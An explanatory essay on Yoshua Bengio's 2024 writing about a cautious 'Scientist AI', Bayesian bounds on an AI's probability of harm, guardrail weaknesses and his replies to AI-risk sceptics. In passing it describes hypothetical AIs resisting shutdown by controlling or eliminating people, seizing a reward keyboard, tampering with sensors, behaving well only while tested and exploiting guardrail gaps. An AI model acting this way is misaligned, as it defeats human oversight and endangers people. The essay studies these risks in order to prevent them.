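# Yoshua Bengio's Blog in 2024: A Cautious Scientist AI, Bounds on Harm, and Replies to Sceptics

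## The 2024 posts and the February proposal for a cautious AI

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data that underlies most current AI systems. He won a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in 2018, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that interviewed him in May 2026, calls him the most cited living scientist in any field. In 2023 he began to warn in public that people might lose control of AI. According to the publication Obsolete, he and Geoffrey Hinton were the lead signatories of a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a blog post of August 2023, he wrote that he had been wrong to ignore the dangerous uses of his research for most of his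 career.

Bengio first proposed a safer design in *AI Scientists*, on 7 May 2023. It describes a system that reads what people have observed and works out theories to explain it, but takes no action in the world. People could then have much of the benefit of advanced AI without first solving the problem of giving an autonomous machine the right goals.

Five posts followed in 2024. In February Bengio published *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, which sets out a rule for rejecting dangerous actions. *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, posted in June, discusses the interim version of a report he chairs under a mandate from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. More than 70 experts contributed to the report, which recommends no policies, at its sponsors' request. On 9 July he answered objections in *Reasoning through arguments against taking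 AI safety seriously*, and on 29 August he published *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. The October post, *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, reprints a paper he wrote for the Aspen Strategy Group, an American policy programme.

### Many explanations for the same data

The February post starts from a flaw in the usual ways of training AI. Maximum likelihood adjusts a neural network to make the recorded data as probable as possible, while reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn as much reward as possible. Both methods produce a single network, which amounts to a single hypothesis, meaning a complete candidate explanation of the data that also predicts the effects of actions. When many hypotheses fit the data equally well, the training objective neither requires keeping more than one nor ensures that the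 one kept is true.

More data of the same kind may not help. Suppose a system has only ever recorded barometer readings and storms. However long its records run, they can fit "the falling needle causes the storm" as well as "the coming storm makes the needle fall". To find out which is right, someone has to push the needle down by hand. Bengio takes from the theory of causality the general point that even infinite observations can fit several causal models, unless they cover every possible intervention. Many interventions can't be carried out. In a December 2023 talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, he gave the example of moving the sun. This matters more for an AI that acts than for one that only forecasts, because each action is an intervention, possibly one that nobody has tried before.

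The same talk gives a toy example in which a robot faces two doors and two theories fit all its data. On the first theory, going left kills people and going right yields cake. On the second, going left yields cake and going right does nothing. A robot that has settled on the second theory goes left with full confidence. If the theories are equally likely and training picks one at random, the chance of a death is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. A robot that keeps track of both theories goes right, and nobody dies whichever is true.

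### The rule for rejecting actions

Bengio's way of keeping track is Bayesian inference, which gives every hypothesis a probability and revises it as data come in. In the February post the hypotheses are computer programs of any length, so that any explanation a human could conceive is somewhere among them. Before the data, a hypothesis H whose description takes L bits gets a prior probability

P(H) ∝ 2^(−L),

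where ∝ means "is proportional to". Each extra bit halves the prior, which is a precise form of the old preference for simple explanations. After the data D, the posterior probability is

P(H | D) ∝ P(H) × P(D | H),

where P(D | H) is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data. A hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts out 1,024 times less probable, and it draws level once it has given the data a probability 1,024 times higher. Hypotheses that the data contradict fall to almost nothing. Those that keep a posterior worth counting are the plausible ones.

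Harm also needs a definition. Bengio wants it written in words, taken from a democratic process or a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the system would weigh every plausible reading of those words. He does not want people to label examples of harm instead, because a network could fit the examples without learning the concept.

The safety argument is then short. If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones and predicts that an action will do major harm, then at least one plausible hypothesis predicts major harm. So if none does, the action is safe. As a formula, the system must reject action a in context c if there is some H for which

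P(H, harm | a, c, D) > threshold.

The left side is the probability that H is true and the action does harm, which equals the posterior of H multiplied by the probability of harm under H. If a hypothesis has a posterior of 0.05 and the probability of harm under it is 0.9, the product is 0.045, and any threshold below 0.045 blocks the action.

The argument depends on the correct hypothesis being plausible. Bengio says it is plausible by definition because it is the best possible account of the data, provided the data are genuine and the hypothesis has a reasonably short description. This seems too quick, because the best account may be longer than a false one, which can then outrank it by a wide margin until enough data have come in. Bengio took up this problem himself in the abstract of his November seminar, which Lummis (2024) circulated in *GSAI Seminar November 2024*. He asks there what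 can go wrong if the true theory is "a minority voice" in the posterior.

### Training a network to estimate the probabilities

Nobody can do this calculation exactly, because it requires summing over exponentially many hypotheses. Prior times likelihood is easy to compute for any one of them. An older technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves among hypotheses in small random steps that favour the more probable ones. According to Bengio, it stays near one peak of probability (a "mode") and may take impractically long to reach another.

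He proposes amortized inference instead, which means doing the heavy computation in advance by training a neural network to give quick estimates. He hopes that the peaks form a pattern. Given peaks at three corners of a square, a network can guess that there is a fourth at the remaining corner, which a random walk would find only by chance. If there is no pattern, the network does no better than the older technique.

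The talk describes one way to train it, with a method from Bengio's group called generative flow networks. Write R(H) for prior times likelihood. The network learns a sampler π(H), which generates hypotheses, and a number S. Training pushes them towards

π(H) × S = R(H) for every H.

Since the probabilities π(H) add up to one, summing both sides over all hypotheses gives S = ΣR(H). Then π(H) = R(H)/S, which is the posterior. Training avoids computing this huge sum by taking one hypothesis at a time and reducing the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. Engineers can train another network on the samples to answer questions directly, such as how likely a given action is to cause harm.

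The rule also requires a search for a hypothesis under which the action would do harm. In the February post, the network guides this search by estimating P(H | harm, a, c, D), the probability of each hypothesis if the action had done harm. Samples from this distribution are likely worst cases, and Bengio compares them to the thought of a disaster that makes a person hesitate. But a search that finds nothing is only evidence of safety. He would prefer a mathematical proof that no such hypothesis exists, which is the approach of his collaborator David Dalrymple. Bengio expected the British research agency ARIA to fund that work.

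More computing power usually makes an AI more dangerous, but under this proposal it is supposed to make the AI safer. The reward in reinforcement learning only approximates what people want, and a stronger optimizer is better at finding where the two differ. Bengio's cartoon in the talk is a system that is rewarded when someone presses a "plus one" key and ends up seizing the keyboard. When a network is trained to estimate the posterior instead, making it larger and training it longer bring the estimate closer to the right answer, and neither requires new observations. The system can also keep sampling before a difficult decision, much as the Go program AlphaGo searches ahead before a move.

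However, the guarantee holds only in the limit where the training error is zero for every hypothesis. The post gives no rate at which real networks would approach that limit, and Bengio described his group's experiments up to then, mostly on causal graphs, as small. After the talk, a listener who had worked on such methods at MIT doubted that amortized inference would carry over to problems outside the training data. Bengio replied that large networks generalize to new cases every day. They do so for familiar kinds of data, but a check on catastrophic actions is most needed in cases unlike any on record.

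### Missing modes

The February post sorts the mistakes the network will make into three kinds. The mildest is inaccurate probabilities, where the network has the right hypotheses but gives them slightly wrong probabilities. Engineers can measure this from the training error and widen the safety margin to match. Another kind is a spurious mode, a false hypothesis that the network treats as plausible. Bengio does not worry much about these because they make the system too cautious, and because they will appear in the network's own samples, so training can check them against the data and correct the estimate.

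A missing mode is a plausible hypothesis to which the network wrongly gives almost no probability. If that hypothesis is the one that predicts harm, the system approves the action with full confidence. Ordinary training does not expose or correct the error, because a network that samples only from its own estimates will almost never generate the missing hypothesis.

One remedy is to sample unlikely hypotheses more often. The training equation above has to hold for every hypothesis, so engineers can choose which ones to train on by any method that gives each some chance of being picked. The simplest method is to flatten the sampler's probabilities. A wild guess does no harm here because the sampler is exploring hypotheses, not taking actions in the world.

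Bengio would also train the system to prefer hypotheses that translate into ordinary language and back with little loss. People could then read its explanations without deciphering the activity inside the network. Trainers could also translate every theory in the scientific literature into the network's terms and make sure that none is missing, which is the remedy he relies on most. The prior favours known theories because the system can cite them instead of spelling them out, and picking one from a catalogue of a million takes only about 20 bits. Bad theories do no lasting damage, since their posterior probability collapses when they fail to fit the data.

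This guarantee is relative to human knowledge. In the December talk, Bengio said it means that "no human would find that particular action outrageously dangerous", and added that the action could still be very dangerous. Even this guarantee is hard to achieve. The literature often shows that an action is harmful only when several papers are combined, such as one on how a compound breaks down and another on the toxicity of what is left. The number of combinations is again exponential, so a network could include every written theory and still miss a combination that a careful expert would have spotted.

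### When belief is spread thin

A second weakness is in the rejection rule itself, so better training would not fix it. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, and all of them predict with certainty that an action will kill people. Each has a posterior of 0.001, so each scores 0.001. If the threshold is 0.01, the rule allows the action even though the probability of harm is 1.

The case is less contrived than it looks, because the hypotheses are complete explanations. In the December talk, a theory includes an account of each data point. Ten yes-or-no details that the data don't settle and that don't affect harm would split one hypothesis into 1,024 versions, each with about a thousandth of the original probability. Lowering the threshold only delays the problem, since twenty such details would produce about a million versions. And when a few hypotheses hold most of the probability,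 a very low threshold would let absurd ones block almost everything.

Spurious modes are also more of a problem than Bengio suggests. Probabilities add up to one, so any probability given to false hypotheses leaves less for the true one. If 99 false hypotheses each get as much as the true one, its posterior is 0.01, and the harm it predicts may get too little weight to reach the threshold.

The talk had a different rule, which also appears in the present text of *AI Scientists*. This rule adds up the scores of all hypotheses and rejects the action if the total, the overall probability of harm, is too high. It handles the thousand hypotheses, but Bengio worried that the correct theory might be "alone in its gang" in predicting disaster, which would make the total small. The February formula seems intended to address this worry, but it cannot, because a sum of positive numbers is never smaller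 than its largest term. At the same threshold, the February rule therefore never rejects an action that the older rule would allow.

The argument in words calls instead for first selecting the plausible hypotheses, then checking the probability of harm under each, without multiplying by the posterior again. A hypothesis could count as plausible if it is at least a hundredth as probable as the leading one. All of the thousand would then qualify, and any of them would block the action, as would a single correct theory that met the threshold. This rule would also produce more false alarms. Alternatively, H could stand for a partial theory, which the post allows, so that versions differing only in irrelevant detail would have their probabilities combined. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) went on to look for provable bounds on the probability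 of harm.

### One network to propose and to reject

In the February design, the system uses the same posterior to find useful actions and to check them for harm. It finds an action by estimating which one would lead to the outcome someone wants, P(action | outcome, c, D), then looks for hypotheses under which that action would lead to harm. Bengio points out that a hypothesis missing from the posterior is missing from both steps.

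This does give some protection. If the network has no hypothesis under which a certain compound attacks nerve cells, it cannot select the compound for that purpose. It cannot produce plans that use knowledge it lacks, which rules out the worst arrangement, where the planner has a working theory of some weapon and the guardrail does not.

Harm can also happen by accident, through a mechanism nobody knows about. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 because they were neither poisonous nor flammable, and chemists worked out only in the 1970s that they destroy the ozone layer. An AI system with only the chemical knowledge of 1930 could have proposed the same compounds for the same sensible reasons, and its guardrail would have allowed them. The system would also have met Bengio's standard of doing no worse than any human.

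The protection also assumes that the two estimates agree. They come from one network given different inputs, and only good training keeps them consistent. A planner that tries many actions and keeps those that pass will tend to select actions whose harm the network underestimates, the same effect Bengio described for rewards. The seminar abstract that Lummis posted raises a related possibility, that training could create loopholes "with an optimistic bias regarding harm".

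### From tools to agents

The oldest objection to the programme is that AIs built as tools tend to give way to agents. A reader raised it within a day of the May 2023 post by pointing to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. Gwern argues that "tool AIs", which only compute and inform, will be less intelligent, less efficient and less economically valuable than agents that act and learn on their own, so people who start with tools will have reason to replace them. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand, one of those resources is the AI itself. Because the AI is an exceptionally good resource, the best plan may well be to use it as an agent.

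Bengio conceded most of this. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, of 24 June 2023, he wrote that it would not be hard to make a question-answering system autonomous by building a wrapper around it. Auto-GPT, a program that used ChatGPT to pursue goals, had already done so. He answered that a recipe for safe AI is not sufficient, and that society must also minimize the risk that someone departs from it. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, from May 2023, suggests that a good start would be to ban giving autonomy to systems more capable than GPT-4, then the strongest public model.

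Bengio also changed the design he first published in *AI Scientists*, in which one safe system both made theories and answered questions. The current text uses "AI Scientist" only for the part that makes theories and calls the part that answers questions an "AI Agent", because an answer to "how do I achieve this goal?" is already a plan. By December 2023, he was calling an AI without agency an incomplete solution because defending against hostile AIs would probably require agents.

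The February rule suits that change of mind, since it takes a proposed action as its input and can check an agent as well as a tool. But it doesn't answer the economic half of the objection. A company or an army that profits from agents may profit more from one that no guardrail slows down, and the mathematics gives it no reason to install a guardrail. Gwern's view of where the market was heading has held up better. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) begin *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* by observing that the leading companies increasingly focus on building generalist agents.

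## The August result: bounding the probability of harm

Companies usually look for dangerous behaviour in an AI system by testing it before release. In his August post, Bengio says that these tests are useful and that the law should require them, but he calls them "spot checks". A test can reveal bad behaviour, but finding none doesn't show that the system is safe. Conditions after release may differ from those in the test, attackers may try things the testers never thought of, and a system that recognizes a test may behave well only until it is over. Bengio wants a guardrail that runs all the time, estimating the risk of each action the system proposes and rejecting any that are too risky.

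Bengio's first attempt at a rule, in February, used a formula that could approve an action that would kill people under every hypothesis. His August post announces *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a paper with better formulas and proofs. Bengio and colleagues published it in 2025 in the proceedings of a conference on uncertainty in AI.

### A committee of wise humans

The paper starts from a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Each member gives a probability that a proposed action will do harm. If nine of them say 1% and the tenth says 90%, the average is about 10%, which is far too low if the tenth is right. The safe course is to use the highest probability any member gives, because the true probability of harm can't be higher than that.

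Real hypotheses are not equally plausible, however, and some possible hypothesis will always predict catastrophe. A guardrail that blocked an action whenever any hypothesis predicted catastrophe would block everything. So the designers need to decide how implausible a hypothesis must be before they can exclude it.

### The bounds

H\* is the true hypothesis, and h(H) is the probability of harm under hypothesis H, given the action, the context and the data. The aim is to find an upper limit on h(H\*) without knowing which hypothesis is true.

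The easier case is i.i.d. data, meaning examples drawn independently from a distribution that does not change. If H\* has a prior above zero and no two hypotheses are identical, its posterior then tends to 1 as data accumulate, so at some point it becomes the most probable hypothesis and stays so. The guardrail looks for the hypothesis G with the largest product P(G | D) × h(G), and takes h(G) as its estimate of the risk. Proposition 3.3 states that after enough data

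h(H\*) ≤ h(G).

In the proof, P(G | D) × h(G) is at least P(H\* | D) × h(H\*) because G has the largest product. Once H\* is the most probable hypothesis, P(G | D) cannot exceed P(H\* | D), so h(G) must be at least as large as h(H\*).

This is the same product as in the February rule, but here it only picks the hypothesis, so when every hypothesis predicts certain death the reported risk is 1. The weakness is that nobody can tell when there is "enough" data. Suppose the true hypothesis still has a posterior of only 0.05 and gives a harm probability of 0.5, while a false one has a posterior of 0.95 and gives a harm probability of 0.1. The false one has the larger product, so the guardrail reports a risk of 0.1 when the real risk is 0.5. An agent's data are also not i.i.d., since its own choices change what it sees next.

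For the general case, Bengio and colleagues use a different fact, that the posterior of the true hypothesis is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior. When the data really come from H\*, the quantity 1/P(H\* | D) never rises on average. They compare it to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from by holding. If such a price had more than a one in twenty chance of growing twentyfold, buying it and waiting would be profitable on average. So for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

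P(H\* | D) ≥ δ × P(H\*) at all times.

With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the posterior of the truth ever drops below a twentieth of its prior. That 5% covers the whole run, however many decisions the system makes. Dividing the largest product by this lower limit gives the weak bound, Proposition 4.3:

h(H\*) ≤ max [P(H | D) × h(H)] / (δ × P(H\*)).

The denominator is often so small that the right side exceeds 1, and then the bound says nothing.

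The stronger bound, Proposition 4.5, first selects the plausible hypotheses and then takes the worst of them. The guardrail ranks all hypotheses from most to least probable. It keeps a hypothesis if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If α < δ × P(H\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

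h(H\*) ≤ the largest h(H) among the hypotheses kept.

This works because the posterior of H\* then stays above α, and the combined posterior is never more than 1, so the guardrail always keeps H\*. The result holds for any amount of data.

### A worked example

Suppose there are three hypotheses, each with a prior of 1/3.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
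| A | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The products add up to 0.077, the ordinary average risk. The i.i.d. rule selects C, which has the largest product, and gives 0.90. Under the stronger general bound, the answer depends on α. B has 0.25 of the 0.95 that A and B have together, or about 26%, and C has 5% of the total. So at α = 0.1 the guardrail keeps A and B and gives 0.10. At α = 0.04 it also keeps C and gives 0.90.

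For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.0167, so the guardrail has to keep C. An α of 0.1 gives slightly less than 70% confidence. At 95% confidence, the weak bound is 0.045 / 0.0167 = 2.7, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

A prior of 1/3 is a very favourable assumption. Under the February prior, a true hypothesis that takes 100 bits to describe has a prior of about 2^(−100), or 8 × 10^(−31). For 95% confidence, α must then be below about 4 × 10^(−32), so the guardrail can ignore almost nothing. A hundred bits is only about twelve characters of text, and any real theory of the world would be far longer.

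This makes the guardrail reject harmless actions too. An exception can be added to the true hypothesis so that everything works as before except that the action under consideration causes a disaster. If nobody has tried the action, no data count against the exception, and only its added length makes the hypothesis less probable. Once the true hypothesis holds most of the probability, a version with up to about 104 extra bits stays in the set. Almost any new action would then be disastrous under some hypothesis that the guardrail has to keep.

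The paper points out that a small α could help prevent sensor tampering. Suppose two hypotheses differ only in what "harm" means, with one counting harm that happens and the other counting harm that the sensors record. While the sensors work, the data can't distinguish between the two. If an agent managed to tamper with the sensors, the records would start to favour the wrong hypothesis. A guardrail with a small enough α keeps both hypotheses, so it could block the first attempt at tampering, provided that the true hypothesis counts tampering as harm.

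### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a toy problem small enough for exact calculation. An agent repeatedly chooses among the ten arms of a slot machine (a "bandit"). Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a hypothesis. An arm's reward is the number of paying features it has, plus random noise. If a single reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the agent dies. The agent favours high rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, and the results cover 10,000 episodes.

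They compared four guardrails, each of which forbids an arm if its estimate of the risk exceeds a threshold. One used the i.i.d. rule, one used the stronger general bound, one used the ordinary average risk, and a "cheating" one had access to the hidden list. With a threshold of 0.1, there were many deaths even under the cheating guardrail. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps dies with probability 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%, so limiting the risk of each action does not keep the total risk low.

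With a low α, the guardrail using the stronger bound rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. With a high α, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, deaths were frequent, and the bound usually underestimated the harm for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5. At intermediate values of α, the stronger bound did about as well as the ordinary average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The i.i.d. rule, whose assumptions do not hold here, was about as cautious as the stronger bound with a low α.

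These results don't show that the benefits of the cautious rules outweigh their drawbacks. But the test favours the ordinary average, because the experimenters drew each hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. An average over the right prior is correct on the whole. The bandit also doesn't test the danger in the committee example, where the system gives too little weight to the truth. It does show how strict the theorem's requirement is, since 95% confidence with 1,024 equally likely lists requires an α below 0.00005.

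### Getting the oracle, and having the truth in the set

All of this assumes an oracle that supplies the posterior and the probability of harm under each hypothesis. When the paper came out, one of the co-authors granted that obtaining the oracle is the hard part and thought Bengio would probably agree.

The paper lists six open problems. Three concern computation: how to estimate the posterior, how to search quickly for a cautious hypothesis, and how to work with partial theories when complete ones are too large. A fourth is how to turn a safety requirement written in ordinary language into a statement that can be given a probability. The last two concern errors. The guardrail may be far too cautious, and the authors suggest addressing this with a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. The network that estimates the risk may also be wrong in ways that an agent learns to exploit. Missing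 modes are a related source of error, since the theorem applies only to a system that includes the true hypothesis in its calculations.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the paper, focuses on the assumption that the set of hypotheses includes the true one, with a prior above zero. The critique argues that if the assumption is false, the guarantee is void and no weaker version remains. Checking the assumption would require showing that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was meant to solve.

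The first charge is slightly too strong. Bengio and colleagues note that with i.i.d. data the posterior will concentrate on whichever hypotheses come closest to the truth in predicting the data. This is somewhat reassuring, but a hypothesis can predict ordinary data almost perfectly and still be wrong about a rare disaster. The posterior may also never settle on one hypothesis. In an example from the appendix, a coin is fair, but the prior allows only two hypotheses, that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same margin. As tosses accumulate, the posterior swings between the two forever, repeatedly coming close to certainty in each.

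Bengio's set of all computer programs answers the second charge, because it is about as broad as a set of hypotheses can be and so probably contains the truth. But the broader the set, the less prior probability each hypothesis tends to get, and α has to shrink along with the prior of the true hypothesis. Broadening the set therefore makes the assumption more likely to hold but the guardrail less useful. The work on partial theories may offer a way out, because it could lead to a bound that doesn't require any one hypothesis to be right about everything.

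### From a guardrail to an honest predictor

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his co-authors made the guardrail one use of a larger design, the Scientist AI. The design keeps the earlier division between a part that makes theories and a part that answers questions, and both parts track their uncertainty. The Scientist AI could also help human scientists and support safer research on more powerful AI. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, it could answer as if it were in a world where it had no influence.

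The design does not settle whether training could still produce a system with its own goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show that this is very unlikely. Their predictor estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Before training, developers label each item in the data as either a fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or a claim that somebody made. A society's web page saying that the Earth is flat becomes "this society said that the Earth is flat", and the predictor has to explain why the society said it, partly by considering whether it is true. The aim is for the predictor to learn about people's goals without adopting them.

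Training also must not depend on the consequences of the predictor's answers. Developers fit the predictor to a fixed set of data and may not choose between saved versions by how well they performed after release. This is the authors' reply to the objection that a predictor might learn to make the world more predictable. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gives the extreme case of an oracle rewarded for future accuracy, whose predictions would be much easier to get right if everyone were dead.

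Chance plays a part in training, so the same method can produce many different predictors. The paper counts a predictor as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answers at all. The main theorem is that at every step of training

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Randomly initialized networks are sorted into groups with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million.

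The proof is only a few lines long, and the hard part is showing that C and R are small. The paper argues that they are but does not prove it, and says that neither can be computed directly in practice. For R, it argues that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, so the guardrail has to miss the danger 10,000 times. If 1% of networks make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000).

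Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and its weak point is the assumption that the mistakes are independent. A single error about what harms a depressed person could cause a network to make all 10,000 mistakes, which would put the share much closer to 1%. They acknowledge in an appendix that the rarity can disappear if the harmful errors lie in directions in which networks with the same training error vary a great deal. On C, they argue that training gives no signal towards dangerous predictors, although accidental correlations could still favour them. They also concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, so questioning it would not reveal them.

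The August bounds limit the probability of harm under the true hypothesis, whereas the 2026 theorem judges danger by the posterior, or what one could reasonably expect from the data. By that measure, a predictor limited to the chemistry of 1930 that recommended chlorofluorocarbons would count as safe. Even so, the paper has to assume that an ideal predictor behind its guardrail would be safe over the long run, since many small risks can add up, as they did for the bandit.

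A more practical gap is that the paper lists what labelling the data must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. Most measurements reach a dataset as somebody's report, so it is not obvious which should count as facts. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio directs research, fairly describes the result in its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

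### Turning the predictor into an agent

Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that Bengio's optimism rose "by a big margin" in a year and that he is "very confident" that AI without hidden goals is possible. He admitted that few people who work on catastrophic risks share this view. He told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to seize power now seems to him more likely than loss of control, because he sees a way to prevent loss of control.

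In the same interview he said the predictor can become an agent. A program would query it for the probability that each possible action would achieve the user's goal and also meet a safety goal, then choose accordingly. To stop the planner from finding gaps in the guardrail, Bengio would again use one network for both, but train it not to optimise hard where the guardrail is uncertain. He said such an agent would have an "exponentially small" chance of achieving a difficult and harmful goal on its own.

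The 2026 paper does not prove this, because it leaves agents built on the predictor out of its scope. LawZero says it is still working on them. According to Bengio, the guarantees also require training from scratch, which his nonprofit could not afford to do at the scale of the leading models. At the time of the interview, even a rough prototype of the predictor was still only planned. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said most safety researchers work on existing systems instead because patches that cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10% would do more good than a method that removes the last 10%. Bengio replied that people should try both.

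*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a response to the 2025 paper, uses Bengio's own February point about causality to argue against him. It says that a system that only observes may never learn what causes what, and will fall behind systems that experiment. A commenter replied that causal assumptions can make up for a lack of experiments and are easy to find, for instance that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right about what causes what. The author answered that such a system would only index human knowledge and would not be a scientist.

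That goes too far, since the training data would include the results of many experiments, and Bengio says the predictor could also work out which new experiments would be most informative. But somebody has to run those experiments, and a laboratory in a hurry would let the AI do it. That would turn the predictor into an agent, which the theorem does not cover.

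## The July replies to arguments against taking AI safety seriously

Guardrails are worth building only if AI poses a danger, and many AI researchers doubt that it does. In July 2024, after a year of public debates, many with his friend Yann LeCun, Bengio answered thirteen groups of objectors. Two of the groups raise rivalry with China and the difficulty of treaties, subjects he returned to in October.

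Bengio's replies share one argument. Companies are racing to build AGI, AI that matches human experts at nearly any cognitive task, and then ASI, which would be well above that level. Nobody knows how to make such a system behave as its developers intend, and if it turned against people, the losses could include human extinction. Anyone who says there is nothing to worry about therefore needs very strong evidence, but Bengio finds that most objectors offer intuitions instead.

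This is a fair demand to make of someone who claims there is no danger. An engineer who wants to open a bridge has to show that it will stand, even if nobody has proved that it will fall. But the argument supports some measures better than others. Safety research requires little compared with what is at stake. Slowing AI down requires far greater sacrifices, so people who propose it owe evidence too. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) put the burden of proof on those people, arguing that a democratic state should not limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

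### AGI as impossible or far away

Some objectors say that AI only predicts the next word, or that it will never be conscious or truly intelligent. Bengio answers that the danger depends on what a system can do and what goals it has. This reply is strong, because a chess program can win whether or not it understands chess.

Others argue that regulation can wait because AGI is decades away. In his 2023 FAQ, Bengio wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led him to shorten his forecast for superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. In July 2024 he still thought that chatbots reasoned and planned worse than people, and that the missing step was to combine GPT-4's knowledge with AlphaGo's planning. But his case for acting early doesn't depend on the forecast, because laws and regulators take years to set up and nobody can be certain that AGI is far enough away for regulation to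 wait safely.

A third group accepts that AGI is possible but doubts that AI will go much further. Bengio replies that, to go further, AI only has to match the best human AI researchers. A company that had trained one such system could run hundreds of thousands of copies, which would work without rest to build a better one. He thinks AI could go from AGI to ASI in a matter of months.

More copies do not mean more computer chips, though, and copies of one system share its blind spots. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of any one of five inputs. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. If they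 were right, many artificial researchers might spend much of their time waiting for computers.

The same survey described an "intelligence explosion", in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument for it about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median estimate was only a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, which makes Bengio's timescale of "months" look fast. But The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, from September 2026, reports that AI does a growing share of AI research and that some researchers say companies are rushing to build self-improving systems.

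### Kind machines and careful companies

Bengio answers people who expect a superintelligent AI to be kind by describing one whose goal is to preserve itself. It would resist being switched off, and the surest way to prevent that might be to control people or get rid of them. Countries make deals because neither side is sure of winning a fight, so an AI that was nearly sure of winning would have less reason to compromise.

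Bengio's simplest explanation of why an AI would want to preserve itself is that someone, perhaps one of the few people who would welcome rule by machines, might give it that goal. This explanation requires no theory of how machines acquire motives. The FAQ cites Chaos-GPT, a program that somebody jokingly told to destroy humanity.

His other answer is that self-preservation helps with almost any goal, since a machine can't finish its task if it is switched off. The argument applies mainly to systems that plan far ahead, and much less to one that stops after a short task. Even for systems that plan far ahead, it shows only that they would prefer to stay on. Concluding that they would kill people requires two more assumptions: that they could, and that killing people would be safer for them than persuading their owners or copying themselves elsewhere. Bengio compares the outcome to the European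 conquest of the Americas, which shows how badly a conflict can go for the weaker side but isn't evidence that there will be one.

Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, believes the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero. In their 2019 essay *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate. They argued that evolution gave some animals this drive, and that machines will lack it unless somebody builds it in. LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a machine with hard-wired basic objectives that it cannot change. He also thinks that language models will not lead to human-level AI, and that it is therefore too early to write safety rules for a kind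 of machine nobody has yet designed.

Bengio's argument assumes only that an AI has a goal that people happen to obstruct, not that it has a drive to dominate. The disagreement is about whether engineers can choose objectives that prevent this, and Bengio gives a better argument on that point in his reply to people who trust companies and existing laws.

Suppose a company gives an AI a main goal G and a safety specification S, written in ordinary language. S is only approximate, because nobody can list everything unacceptable in advance. If the AI can easily achieve G while respecting every reading of S, no problem arises. If it can't, it has to search harder, and it is likely to find plans that satisfy the letter of S but not the spirit, as corporate lawyers do with tax law.

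For example, suppose 1,000 harmful plans would achieve G and S mistakenly permits 1% of them, or ten. If 990 harmless plans would also achieve G, 1% of the permitted plans are harmful. If G is so difficult that only ten harmless plans would achieve it, half of the permitted plans are harmful, even though the specification is equally good. An AI that ranks plans by how well they achieve G may be even more likely to choose a harmful one, since ignoring safety often gets better results.

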